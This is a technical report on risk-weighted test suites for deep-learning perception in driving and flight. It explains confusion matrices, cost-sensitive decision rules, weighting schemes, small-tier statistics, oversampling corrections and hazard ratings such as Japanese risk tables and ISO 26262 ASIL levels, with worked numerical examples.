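# Risk-weighted and prioritised test suites for deep-learning systems in driving and flight

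## Test suites, accuracy and risk: the background

A risk-weighted test suite is a set of test inputs in which errors that could do more harm count for more. This report covers test suites for deep-learning systems, or neural networks, which turn an input such as a camera image into an answer through many layers of arithmetic. That arithmetic uses thousands or millions of numbers, called network weights, which a training procedure has fitted to labelled examples. Car makers use neural networks to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and aircraft makers are studying them for finding runways.

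A deep-learning network has no written rules for what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers inspect its answers instead. They run the network on a test suite, a fixed set of inputs with known correct answers, and count how often it is right. This count usually weights every input equally. Researchers and safety engineers have proposed supplementing it with a count that sorts errors by risk, and some have built methods that use the sorting to decide which errors to remove first.

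### What a network puts out, and how a test suite scores it

A classifier handles an image that shows one thing. It puts out a number for every class on a fixed list, and the class with the highest number is the predicted class. If the numbers are 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.40 for rider and 0.05 for vehicle, the predicted class is pedestrian, exactly as it would be at 0.99. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the predicted class matches the true one. You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, write it in the standard way:

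$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I\big(p(x_i)=y_i\big)$$

Here *N* is the number of test inputs, *p(xᵢ)* is the predicted class of input *i*, *yᵢ* is its true class, and *I* equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average of *I* over all inputs in the suite, so every misclassification lowers it by the same amount, whatever the kind of error.

A confusion matrix keeps the kinds apart. The one below is imaginary and covers 1,000 images.

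| True class | Predicted pedestrian | Predicted rider | Predicted vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 180 | 15 | 5 | 200 |
| Rider | 12 | 80 | 8 | 100 |
| Vehicle | 3 | 7 | 690 | 700 |

Each row holds the images of one true class, and each column holds the images that received one predicted class. The correct answers lie on the diagonal and total 950 (180 + 80 + 690), for an accuracy of 95%. Every other cell is a misclassification type, such as the 5 pedestrians classified as vehicles. The accuracy is high in large part because vehicles make up 70% of the suite and are easy for this network, which is much less accurate on riders. A different network that classified 20 pedestrians as vehicles and none as riders, with the other rows unchanged, would also score 95%.

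Recall is the share of a class's true members that the network labels correctly, so it uses the counts in a row. The network labelled 80 of the 100 riders correctly, which gives a recall of 80%. Precision is the share of the network's predictions of a class that are correct, so it uses the counts in a column. The network labelled 102 images as riders, and 80 of them were riders, which gives a precision of 78%.

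A detector's task is harder than a classifier's because it must find objects as well as classify them. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) describe a detector's output for each object as the coordinates of a box, an "objectness" score between 0 and 1 for whether the box contains anything, and a probability for each class. Objectness multiplied by the class probability gives a confidence score, but they warn that this score often overstates or understates the real uncertainty. A detector can produce thousands of overlapping boxes for a single image. A clean-up step removes the duplicates, and a threshold then discards the low-scoring ones. Lowering the threshold finds more real objects but also lets through more false detections.

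To score a detector, the tester matches predicted boxes to true ones. The measure of fit is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. A predicted box counts as correct if this ratio exceeds a set level, commonly 0.5, and the class is right. A predicted box without a match is a false positive, and a true object without a match is a false negative, or miss. Precision and recall follow as before, but both now shift with the confidence threshold. Average precision sums up the whole trade-off for one class by averaging precision over levels of recall. In the older eleven-point version,

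$$AP=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{r\in\{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1\}}\bar p(r)$$

where *p̄(r)* is the highest precision that the detector reaches at recall *r* or above. Mean average precision then averages over the classes, each counting the same however many objects it contains. Some benchmarks average once more, over ten levels of required overlap from 0.5 to 0.95.

These averages don't reflect the consequences of errors. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead on a collision course. The overlap rule has a similar problem in flight. A box can pass at 0.5 and still cut off part of the runway, although the next stage of the landing system needs the runway's corners. Zouzou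 and colleagues note that the estimate of the aircraft's position becomes unreliable with fewer than three corners in view. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, found that all but one of the leading benchmark measures of the time measured only average similarity to a reference dataset. The exception measured how far an error changed the vehicle's planned path.

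### Severity, risk and risk tiers

Safety engineers already have definitions of severity and risk. FAME's *Severity* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, takes its definition from ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics. It defines severity as an estimate of how much harm one or more people could suffer in a potentially hazardous event. The standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

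For cars, the literature repeatedly uses two factors to describe the probability side of risk. Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to meet the situation in normal or foreseeable use. Controllability is how well the driver, or anyone else at risk, could still avoid the harm by reacting in time. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for risk assessment assisted by language models, includes a deliberately crude set of rules that illustrates such ratings. The rules give severity the top grade whenever the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist, and otherwise base it on the difference in speed. For exposure, city streets and motorways start at the highest grade and parking starts one grade lower. Real hazard analysis, the systematic study of which failures lead to which harms, takes much more judgement.

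A risk tier is a group of inputs or errors that someone has judged to carry a similar risk and that the tester reports together. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018) sketched an early version for neural networks in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*. They took a confusion matrix of pedestrian, vehicle and background (nothing there) and marked each type of misclassification with plus signs. A pedestrian taken for background got four, a vehicle taken for background three, and a pedestrian taken for a vehicle two. A vehicle taken for a pedestrian got one, as did background taken for either. The stated reason for the top mark, that pedestrians are unprotected, is sensible, but the marks are not based on accident data. They also cover only severity, not how often a car meets each situation or at what speed.

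Plus signs also don't specify how much more a bad error should count. A tester can report a separate error rate for each tier, or multiply the errors in each tier by a weight and add the results into a risk score. For a risk score, somebody has to decide whether an error with four plus signs counts four times as much as an error with one, or a thousand times as much.

Papers on testing neural networks use "priority" in two senses. In the first, an input has high priority if it is likely to expose an error. Labelling images takes human time, so a tester may start with those for which the network's two highest class scores are nearly equal. In the second, an error has high priority if it would do a lot of harm. DistrRep, a repair method described by You et al., for example, treats some misclassifications as more critical than others and combines its corrections according to their risk levels.

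Ranking test images by the network's uncertainty can give nearly the opposite order to ranking them by risk. The network may well misclassify a blurred van that could be a small lorry, but that error hardly matters. An error is much less likely with a pedestrian at the kerb in good light, but it could kill someone. A suite built to find errors efficiently may therefore contain few of the serious ones. Risk also depends on a probability, but it is the probability of harm in traffic, and the network's uncertainty about a test image is at most one factor in that.

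### From a wrong answer to an accident

The network is one part of a vehicle. In the usual arrangement, described by Hoss and colleagues, perception software merges data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of surrounding objects. A planner uses the list to choose a path, and the brakes and steering carry it out. The list may omit a road user, include an object that isn't there, or give an object the wrong class or speed. A confusion matrix for three types of road user shows only the errors in class.

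ISO sets out the steps between such an error and an injury. A condition in the scene, such as an odd road sign, exposes a weakness in one component, which then produces a wrong output. That output, alone or combined with wrong outputs from other components, leads to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Harm follows only if the scene contains someone or something to hit and nobody regains control in time. In the standard's own example, an emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. If the road behind is empty, the braking is only a nuisance. The standard also distinguishes weaknesses that lead to hazardous behaviour directly from those that do so only when combined with another component's weakness. A camera network that misses a cyclist may belong to either kind, depending on whether the radar detects the cyclist and whether the planner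 uses the radar's detection.

Most errors seem to stop early in this chain. On two large sets of recorded driving, Kaul and colleagues estimated how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each detection error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the levels they chose as critical, though different levels would give different percentages. A recording also cannot show what the car would have done next, since the system may detect the object half a second later and adjust. Engineers need closed-loop simulation to test this, because the system's outputs then steer the simulated vehicle and change its later sensor input.

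Pipelines can pass errors on as well as absorb them. In the landing system that Zouzou and colleagues studied, the detector finds the runway and crops the image, a second stage locates the corners in the crop, and a third computes the aircraft's position from the corners. A bad crop degrades the results of both later stages. So the risk of a misclassification type depends partly on the rest of the system, and the same error may belong in different tiers in different vehicles.

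### Retraining, fine-tuning and repair

When tests find errors that matter, engineers have to change the network. Retraining runs the training procedure again, usually with new or better-chosen examples. Fine-tuning trains the existing network further for a while on a smaller set. Repair changes a trained network to remove chosen errors, often by altering a few weights that a search (fault localisation) has identified as most responsible. Usage varies, and *PRUNE* (2025) also counts retraining and fine-tuning as repair, along with changing weights directly and attaching a small "patch" network to the old one.

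Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive, and it may be impossible if the original data are private or the network came from a supplier. *PRUNE* points out that retraining also does not guarantee that old errors will disappear or that new ones will not appear. *RepTran* (2026) treats retraining and repair as complementary, with full retraining for better overall performance when time and data allow, and repair for more controlled changes when they do not. Early evidence for that control came from *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), which cut a small image classifier's most frequent type of misclassification by 27.5% without extra training data, and disturbed other behaviour less than retraining did. However, the most frequent type need not be the most harmful.

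Even a more controlled repair can have side effects, because every input passes through the same network weights. Suppose the last step of a network distinguishes riders from pedestrians by computing 2 × (visible wheels) − 1 × (upright figure), where a positive result means rider and a negative result means pedestrian. A pedestrian pushing a bicycle, with wheels 0.6 and upright figure 1.0, scores +0.2 and is wrongly classified as a rider. Lowering the first weight from 2 to 1.5 corrects the error by changing the score to −0.1. But the same change lowers the score of a rider half hidden behind a parked car, with wheels 0.5 and upright figure 0.9, from +0.1 to −0.15, so the network now mistakes the rider for a pedestrian. A repair that makes a correct answer wrong in this way causes a break, which many papers call a regression.

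A change can cause many breaks, which You et al. measure as the share of all test inputs that were right before the change and wrong after it. One of the 16 retraining methods they compared fixed 36.49% of the errors and had a break rate of 12.39%. The first figure is a share of the errors and the second a share of all inputs, so subtracting one from the other does not give the change in accuracy. If a network started out wrong on a third of its inputs, those rates would mean that retraining corrected about 12% of all inputs and broke about 12%. Accuracy would hardly change, although roughly a quarter of the answers would have switched between right and wrong.

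Requiring that a repair break no correct answers can leave few errors repaired. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried this at Fujitsu on a network that sorts images of cars into seven classes. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling, but some individual correct answers still broke. For front and rear views, they found settings without breaks, but these made few repairs. When they allowed no breaks in either the training or the test data, they got almost no repairs, sometimes 0 or 1. They also noticed that their search had an unintended bias towards images that were easy to repair or had many others like them, because it gave every repaired image the same value. They asked for methods that account for the importance of each case.

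Risk tiers are one way to supply that importance, and the case for them depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether uniform scores mislead in practice, or whether the more accurate networks are mostly safer anyway. The second is whether people can assign tiers reliably, so that two competent teams would give the same errors much the same tiers. The third is whether counting errors by tier would lead a developer to choose a different system or repair than accuracy alone would.

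## Theory: when accuracy and expected harm rank systems differently

Whether a uniform score misleads depends on which errors a system makes and what each one costs. Let $f_{ij}$ be the share of test inputs with true class *i* and predicted class *j*, and let $c_{ij}$ be the average harm that follows from that misclassification type. The average includes all the times when the error comes to nothing. Expected harm per input is then

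$$H=\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

If every cost equals 1, the sum is the share of wrong answers, which is 1 minus the accuracy. So ranking systems by accuracy also assigns costs to errors, and makes them all equal. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, object to this in medicine, where a missed illness and a false alarm rarely do equal harm.

Grouping test cases into tiers shortens the expected-harm sum, because all errors in a tier share one weight. For example, two systems might be compared on 10,000 street images, sorted into tiers by how much harm an error on each image could do.

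| Tier | Images | Weight per error | Errors of System A | Errors of System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Middle | 1,800 | 10 | 90 | 72 |
| Low | 8,000 | 1 | 90 | 224 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 200 | 300 |

System A has an accuracy of 98.0% and System B 97.0%. Their risk scores are

$$R_A=20\cdot100+90\cdot10+90\cdot1=2{,}990$$
$$R_B=4\cdot100+72\cdot10+224\cdot1=1{,}344$$

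and the less accurate system does less than half the weighted harm.

A risk score of 1,344 is hard to interpret on its own. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, divide the cost of the errors by the cost of getting everything wrong, which gives a percentage that equals the ordinary error rate when all costs are equal. Getting all 10,000 images wrong would cost 46,000, so System A's 2.0% error rate becomes a weighted 6.5%, while System B's 3.0% becomes 2.9%. In their own experiments, one classifier of toxic comments had an error rate of 5.3% but a weighted error of only 1.8%, because it mostly failed on comments that human labellers had also disagreed about. This shows that accuracy can understate a system's performance as well as overstate it, but the costs in that experiment measure how clear-cut a case is, not how dangerous, so the result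 doesn't carry over to pedestrians.

### Choosing the cheapest answer instead of the likeliest

System B could be the same network as System A with a different rule for turning probabilities into answers.

Suppose the network assigns probability *p(i|x)* to each class *i* for an input *x*. If the system answers *j*, the expected cost of that answer is the sum of each possible mistake's cost times its probability. Total expected harm is the average of these costs over all inputs, so a system minimises the total by minimising the cost on each input separately:

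$$\hat y(x)=\arg\min_j \sum_i c_{ij}\,p(i|x)$$

with $c_{ii}=0$ for a correct answer. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out this rule and its odd-looking consequence, that it can be best to act as if one class is true when another is more probable. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, give a small example. A network puts 60% on a patch of image being street and 40% on its being a dog. Taking a dog for street costs 2, and taking street for a dog costs 1. Answering "street" then has an expected cost of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "dog", so the system should answer "dog". With equal costs the rule picks the most probable class, which is what most classifiers do by default.

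With two answers the rule reduces to a threshold. A car should react to a possible pedestrian when the expected cost of ignoring a real one exceeds that of braking for nothing, or

$$p>\frac{c_{\text{false alarm}}}{c_{\text{false alarm}}+c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed pedestrian is weighted 100 times as heavily as needless braking, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1/101, or about 1%, so it will brake very often. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can raise recall for humans until there are no misses, but the car then brakes so often for other things that it is unusable. Needless braking should be weighted more heavily if it also causes rear-end collisions.

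The rule is only as good as the probabilities. In *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification*, Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) rotated a handwritten 1 and found that a standard network confidently classified it as a 7 at 70 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at slightly larger angles. If a network gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.1% when the true chance is 5%, it will still miss the pedestrian under the 1% threshold. Flores and colleagues note that the estimated probabilities need only be on the same side of the threshold as the true ones. But checking this near 1% means distinguishing a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, which takes a lot of data.

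Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, shows how much of a safety gain can come from the decision threshold alone. The task was to predict, about five seconds ahead, whether a small simulated robot would stray from its path (cost 1), nearly hit something (5) or collide (25). A simple linear classifier reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.853, but missed 14.9% of the severe failures. All the severe failures were near-misses, because the main simulation produced no collisions. Weighting the training examples by cost cut the misses to 1.5% but raised the false-alarm rate from 14.3% to 33.3%. A more elaborate weighting that also accounted for speed, distance and sensor noise cut the misses to 0.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 49.9%. When Ferzana compared the two weighted versions at the same false-alarm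 rate, they missed nearly the same share of severe failures (1.4% and 1.6%).

Better classifiers did well with ordinary training. One based on decision trees had an F1 score of 0.991 and missed only 0.2% of the severe failures. In that experiment, the more accurate model was also safer, and misclassification costs mattered mainly for a model too simple for the task.

Elkan advised training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, when choosing the answer. Kang and Mussmann's results with newer models fit this advice fairly well. Weighting or resampling the training examples by cost helped inconsistently, although the same costs changed the evaluation a lot.

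### How far the ranking depends on the weights

The weights of 100, 10 and 1 are round numbers, and real ones have to come from expert judgement, surveys or accident data. It helps to know how wrong they can be before the ranking changes. Fix the low weight at 1 and write $w_H$ and $w_M$ for the other two. System B has the lower risk score when

$$20w_H+90w_M+90>4w_H+72w_M+224$$

which simplifies to

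$$16w_H+18w_M>134$$

With weights of 100 and 10, the left side is 1,780, so the condition holds by a wide margin. Even if a middle-tier error counts no more than a low-tier one, System B ranks higher whenever the high-tier weight exceeds 7.25. So two teams could disagree over whether a high-tier error is 10 or 1,000 times as bad as a low-tier one and still choose the same system.

Milder weights reverse the choice of system. Ferzana's main ratio of 25, 5 and 1 gives 490 and favours System B, but the paper's mildest ratio of 5, 2 and 1 gives 116 and favours System A. The milder ratio made less difference in Ferzana's experiment, where cost-weighted training with it still left only 4.0% of severe failures undetected. How much the weights matter therefore has to be worked out for each case.

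A common shortcut is to number the tiers 3, 2 and 1 and use the numbers as weights, but these numbers express only an order. In the example, they give System A a score of 330 and System B 380, which ranks System A first. Labelling the tiers 10, 2 and 1 would keep the same order but rank System B first. Adding up the plus signs of Cheng and colleagues creates the same problem.

Multiplying severity and frequency levels can also misrank hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 faults in tables that combine the two levels, including risk inversion, where the larger risk gets the lower rating. Suppose severity levels 1, 2 and 3 stand for 1, 10 and 1,000 units of harm per event, and frequency levels 1, 2 and 3 stand for 1, 10 and 100 events a year. A hazard at level 2 on both scales scores 4 and does 100 units of harm a year, while a hazard at severity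 3 and frequency 1 scores 3 and does 1,000 units.

Sometimes the order of the tiers is all a tester needs. Write $E_H$, $E_M$ and $E_L$ for the errors in each tier. The risk score can be rearranged as

$$R=(w_H-w_M)E_H+(w_M-w_L)(E_H+E_M)+w_L(E_H+E_M+E_L)$$

Suppose no weight is negative and a higher tier never weighs less than a lower one. One system is then at least as good as another under every such choice of weights if it has no more errors in the high tier, no more in the top two tiers together, and no more overall. System A's running totals are 20, 110 and 200, and System B's are 4, 76 and 300. System B has the lower total in the first two cases but not the third, so which system is better depends on the weights. If System B had made 120 low-tier errors instead of 224, its totals would be 4, 76 and 196, and it would be at least as good as System A under any of these weights, even with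 more low-tier errors (120 to 90).

Cost tables can also mislead when their entries are measured from different baselines. Elkan's example is a well-known dataset on bank loans, in which the cost is 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing one who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. The 5 is money lost, but the 1 is only profit forgone. A bank that makes four loans, all repaid, gains 4. A bank with four customers, one for each combination of lending or refusing and good or bad borrower, loses 4. The true difference between the banks is 8, but the table gives 6. When two systems are tested on the same suite, this kind of error adds the same amount to both scores and doesn't change their ranking. It can mislead when scores are compared across suites with different mixes of inputs.

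### Weighted sums, limits and strict priority

Instead of using a weighted sum, a tester can set a separate error limit for each tier, or compare systems on the high tier first and use the next tier only to break a tie. Two more imaginary systems show how these methods differ. System C is System B after a repair that fixed 150 low-tier errors but introduced one high-tier error. System D is extremely cautious about high-tier images and poor at everything else. The table uses error limits of 3% for the high tier, 5% for the middle and 3% for the low.

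| System | High, middle and low errors | Accuracy | Risk score | Limits | Rank under strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 90, 90 | 98.0% | 2,990 | Fails high | 4 |
| B | 4, 72, 224 | 97.0% | 1,344 | Meets all | 2 |
| C | 5, 72, 74 | 98.5% | 1,294 | Meets all | 3 |
| D | 3, 360, 1,000 | 86.4% | 4,900 | Fails middle and low | 1 |

The weighted sum ranks System C above System B. At these weights, any repair that fixes more than 100 low-tier errors can break one high-tier answer and still improve the risk score. The repair reduces total harm if the weights reflect the actual harm from each error. But if someone chose 100 because it is a round number, the repair has put a pedestrian at risk to improve the score on vans and lorries.

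Limits block such a trade once a tier has reached its maximum. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, which holds the worst errors below a stated rate and then makes the others as rare as possible. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) extends it from two classes to many. The approach requires a tolerable rate of missed pedestrians, but not a weight for each one. Under a mathematical condition called strong duality, the best classifier within the limits also minimises some weighted sum of the error rates. Each limit that binds adds weight to its class in that sum, so a strict limit has the same effect as a large weight.

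Tian and Feng also show that several limits may be impossible to meet at once. If the limits in the example were 2% in the high tier and 1.2% in the low tier, System A would exceed the high-tier limit and System B the low-tier limit, and perhaps no available network could meet both. Limits also don't rank the systems that meet them. Systems B and C both pass, and so would a system with no high-tier errors.

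Limits can apply to accidents as well as to test errors. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm* by Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), every class of consequence, from a scare to a death, has a maximum frequency. If $f_{jk}$ is how often incidents of type *k* lead to consequence *j*, the vehicle must satisfy

$$\sum_k f_{jk}<F_j \quad\text{for every } j$$

where $F_j$ is the most that class *j* allows. One incident type can draw on several budgets. In an illustration with made-up figures, 70% of slow collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones. Warg and colleagues add a warning about totals: a design could stay within its budget for deaths and still place all of those deaths on children, if children were the hardest to avoid. A high tier can likewise meet its limit while one group inside it does badly.

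*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) converts an accident limit into a limit per encounter by dividing the average time between encounters by the minimum time allowed between accidents. If a pedestrian steps out every 10 hours and the accident limit is one serious collision in 10 million hours, the car may hit at most one in a million of those pedestrians. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that civil aviation also sets numerical targets for failure conditions classed as major or worse.

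Strict priority comes from planning for automated driving. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) ranks the rules that a car should follow and allows it to break a lower rule to satisfy a higher one. A rulebook can leave two rules unranked against each other. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, ranks whole groups of rules this way, so that collision avoidance outranks all comfort rules. Applied to error counts, strict priority puts System D first because it has one fewer high-tier error (3 against 4), even though it has 288 more middle-tier errors and 776 more low-tier ones.

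A weighted sum can reproduce strict priority on this suite, but only with very large weights. If the low weight is 1, the middle weight must exceed 8,000, so that one middle-tier error outweighs every possible low-tier error, and the high weight must exceed 14 million. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 are far too small. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied the same question for a car's path planner in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*. Such planners often replace a strict ranking of safety, legal and comfort rules with a sum weighted 100:10:1. Large ratios between the tiers were not what mattered. In some situations the comfort rules needed a weight of about 89, relative to 1 for driving performance, and the usual scheme gave them 10. No single set of weights reproduced the strict ranking throughout a driving episode. The numbers don't transfer to a test suite, because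 a planner's options vary continuously and a suite's error counts don't, but both cases show that a weighted sum with round weights is not equivalent to a strict ranking.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, combines priority with limits. Each rule has a threshold, and only the excess above it counts:

$$e_i=\max(q_i-\gamma_i,\,0)$$

where $q_i$ is the risk under rule *i* and $\gamma_i$ the acceptable level. With a 3% threshold on the high tier, Systems B, C and D all have an excess of zero there, so the middle tier decides and System D drops out. This seems the most sensible of the schemes when people can agree on an order and on tolerable rates but not on costs. Wongpiromsarn also lets each rule use its own measure of risk, since an average can hide a rare outcome with severe consequences. One alternative is to average over only the worst few per cent of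 outcomes.

### How little a small tier can show

System D ranks first by one image in 200, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Small tiers generally have this problem, and the high tier is usually the smallest.

System B made 4 errors in 200 high-tier images, a rate of 2%. The 95% Wilson interval for its true error rate runs from about 0.8% to 5%. System B therefore meets the 3% limit on the test images, but its true rate could still be above 3%. To show at 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3%, System B could make at most one error in 200 images.

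The comparison with System A is more reliable. System A's 20 errors give an interval of roughly 6.6% to 15%, which doesn't overlap System B's. Since both systems were tested on the same images, a better check uses only the images that one got right and the other got wrong. Even if the systems shared no errors, which would make 24 such images, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 only about 1.5 times in a thousand.

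The weights in a risk score multiply the uncertainty from its smallest tier. Only 4 of System B's 300 errors are high-tier, but because each has a weight of 100, they account for about 85% of the statistical variance of its score. The score of 1,344 has a margin of about 420 either way, and testing more low-tier images would hardly narrow it.

A perfect result proves less than it seems to. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent inputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

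$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A system that makes no errors on 200 images could still have an error rate of about 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs without an error, or about 4,700 with one error.

The test inputs must also be independent. A camera that records ten frames a second collects 3,000 frames in five minutes, perhaps on one street with a handful of pedestrians. If the network recognises a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, so the number of separate encounters is a better measure of how much evidence the test provides than the number of frames.

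### Oversampling rare dangers, and undoing it

High-tier images make up 2% of the example suite. Collecting 3,000 of them at that rate would take 150,000 images, nearly all from the tiers where more images are least useful. It is more practical to oversample, which means deliberately collecting a larger share of dangerous inputs than ordinary traffic would supply. These have to be new inputs, because duplicating an image adds no information to a test, although it can help in training.

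Oversampling makes the high-tier error rate more precise and does not bias it, as long as the extra images are typical of their tier. It does distort every total across tiers. To recover real-world figures, the tester multiplies each result by the tier's share of real traffic divided by its share of the suite. Flores and colleagues give this correction for two classes, and it works for tiers in the same way:

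$$H_{\text{real}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{\pi_t}{q_t}\,w_t E_t$$

Here *N* is the number of test inputs, $\pi_t$ is the tier's real share, $q_t$ its share of the suite, $w_t$ its weight and $E_t$ its errors.

This correction can change which system ranks first. Suppose that in real driving only 0.1% of images are high-tier and 5% are middle-tier, with the rest low-tier. Each high-tier error in the suite then counts for a twentieth of what it did. Per 10,000 real images, at weights of 100, 10 and 1, System A's risk score becomes 457 and System B's 486, so System A is now slightly ahead. System B would need a high-tier weight above about 136 to regain the lead. The suite's 2% share of high-tier images had acted as a hidden extra weight on top of the explicit 100. A tester who oversamples dangerous images and also weights them, without correcting for the sampling, counts the danger twice. Reporting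 error rates separately by tier avoids the problem, because a tier's share of the suite doesn't affect its error rate.

Training on an oversampled set distorts the network's probabilities in a similar way, and Elkan shows how to correct them for a new base rate. The correction multiplies the reported odds by the real odds of the class and divides by its odds in the training set. Suppose pedestrians made up half of the training images but make up 2% of real ones. A reported 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 9 × 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.18, a probability of about 16%. This is still above the 1% threshold for braking, but a reported 30% falls below it, to just under 0.9%.

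Both corrections assume that each class or tier contains the same mix of images in the suite as on the road, and that only its frequency differs. If a team fills its high tier with pedestrians filmed at night, that mix changes, and reweighting the whole tier can't correct for it. The team would also need to know the share of night scenes and weight them separately.

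## Expert judgement and surveys: how errors are assigned to risk tiers

The comparison of Systems A and B used tiers that were already assigned. To assign them, somebody has to list the errors that a network can make, work out what each could lead to on the road, and place each in a tier. Japan's National Institute of Informatics did this with car makers and safety experts, as part of a project on repairing neural networks, and explained some of its reasoning for the tiers.

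### The Japanese safety benchmark

Ishikawa (2023), the project's leader, argued in *要求に応じ信頼できるAIを仕立て上げるための"Engineerable AI"技術* that an average accuracy such as 85% cannot show that a system is safe, because makers of driving systems need to reduce several specific high-risk errors. The National Institute of Informatics (2023) reported a prototype benchmark for this purpose in a March press release, *Techniques for Effectively and Efficiently Mitigating Risks by Misperception*. A working group that included practitioners from car makers sorted 12 misclassification types into three risk levels and defined a total risk score.

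Ishikawa and Arcaini (2023), in *深層ニューラルネットワークに対する分散型修正技術 DistrRep*, outline a score that combines a network's error rates and accounts for the size of each risk. Testers cut single objects out of an existing set of driving images and have the network classify them. They measure the error rate for each type of misclassification, then merge the rates into the score. The project used this score to compare repair methods.

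Each level is recorded in a row of a risk table. *自動運転の安全性に向けたAI修正技術*, a 2023 poster by Ishikawa, Yoshioka and colleagues on repairing AI for safe driving, shows two such rows. The first lists an error (a pedestrian is classified as a motorcycle rider), a scene (the pedestrian is in front of the car) and a hazard (the car does not brake and hits the pedestrian). The risk level is 5, and the network's error rate is 4%, which the last column marks as tolerable.

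The other row has the reverse error, a rider classified as a pedestrian, in a scene with another vehicle close behind. The hazard is that the car brakes needlessly and is hit from behind. The risk level is 3, the error rate is 35%, and the last column marks it as not tolerable.

So the more dangerous error passes and the less dangerous one fails. This makes sense if each row has its own limit, at least 4% for the first and below 35% for the second, but the poster doesn't give the limits. If every error in the first row led to the hazard described, a car that met 1,000 pedestrians would hit 40 of them, so a 4% rate could be tolerable only if the rest of the vehicle caught nearly all the errors. The rows are probably illustrations rather than results, because Ishikawa, Arcaini and Yoshioka printed them again with the same figures on a 2024 poster, and a risk level of 5 does not obviously fit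 a three-level scale.

The table of plus signs that Cheng and colleagues published in 2018 is earlier and simpler. It assigns a severity mark directly to each type of misclassification, without specifying a scene or hazard. Cheng and colleagues noted that weighting errors is standard in machine learning and that the problem in traffic is how to choose the weights. They suggested using the marks both to score a network and to penalise its errors during training. In both their table and the Japanese one, mistaking a pedestrian for another road user is worse than the reverse. But Cheng and colleagues gave the lowest mark to mistaking a vehicle for a pedestrian, while the Japanese table puts a similar error at level 3, apparently because a vehicle is close behind.

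### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

Car makers have rated hazards on fixed scales for years under ISO 26262. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes how engineers list possible malfunctions, combine each with an operating situation, and grade the resulting event on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries), and exposure from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability runs from C0 (people can easily avoid the harm) to C3, which *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) describes as difficult or impossible to control.

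A table in the standard converts the three grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). In the table, a sum of the three grades equal to 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is lower or any grade is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

ISO 26262 was written for faults, but a network that misreads an image may be working exactly as its makers built it. ISO 21448, the separate standard for such weaknesses, uses the scales from ISO 26262, as *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains, so the two errors on the Japanese posters can be rated on them. The grades below are plausible illustrations, not official ratings.

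| Error and scene | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in town taken for a rider; an attentive driver can still brake | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| The same, in a car with no driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Rider in town taken for a pedestrian; a car behind runs into the braking car at low speed | S1 | E4 | C2 | A |
| The same on a motorway, with a lorry close behind | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |

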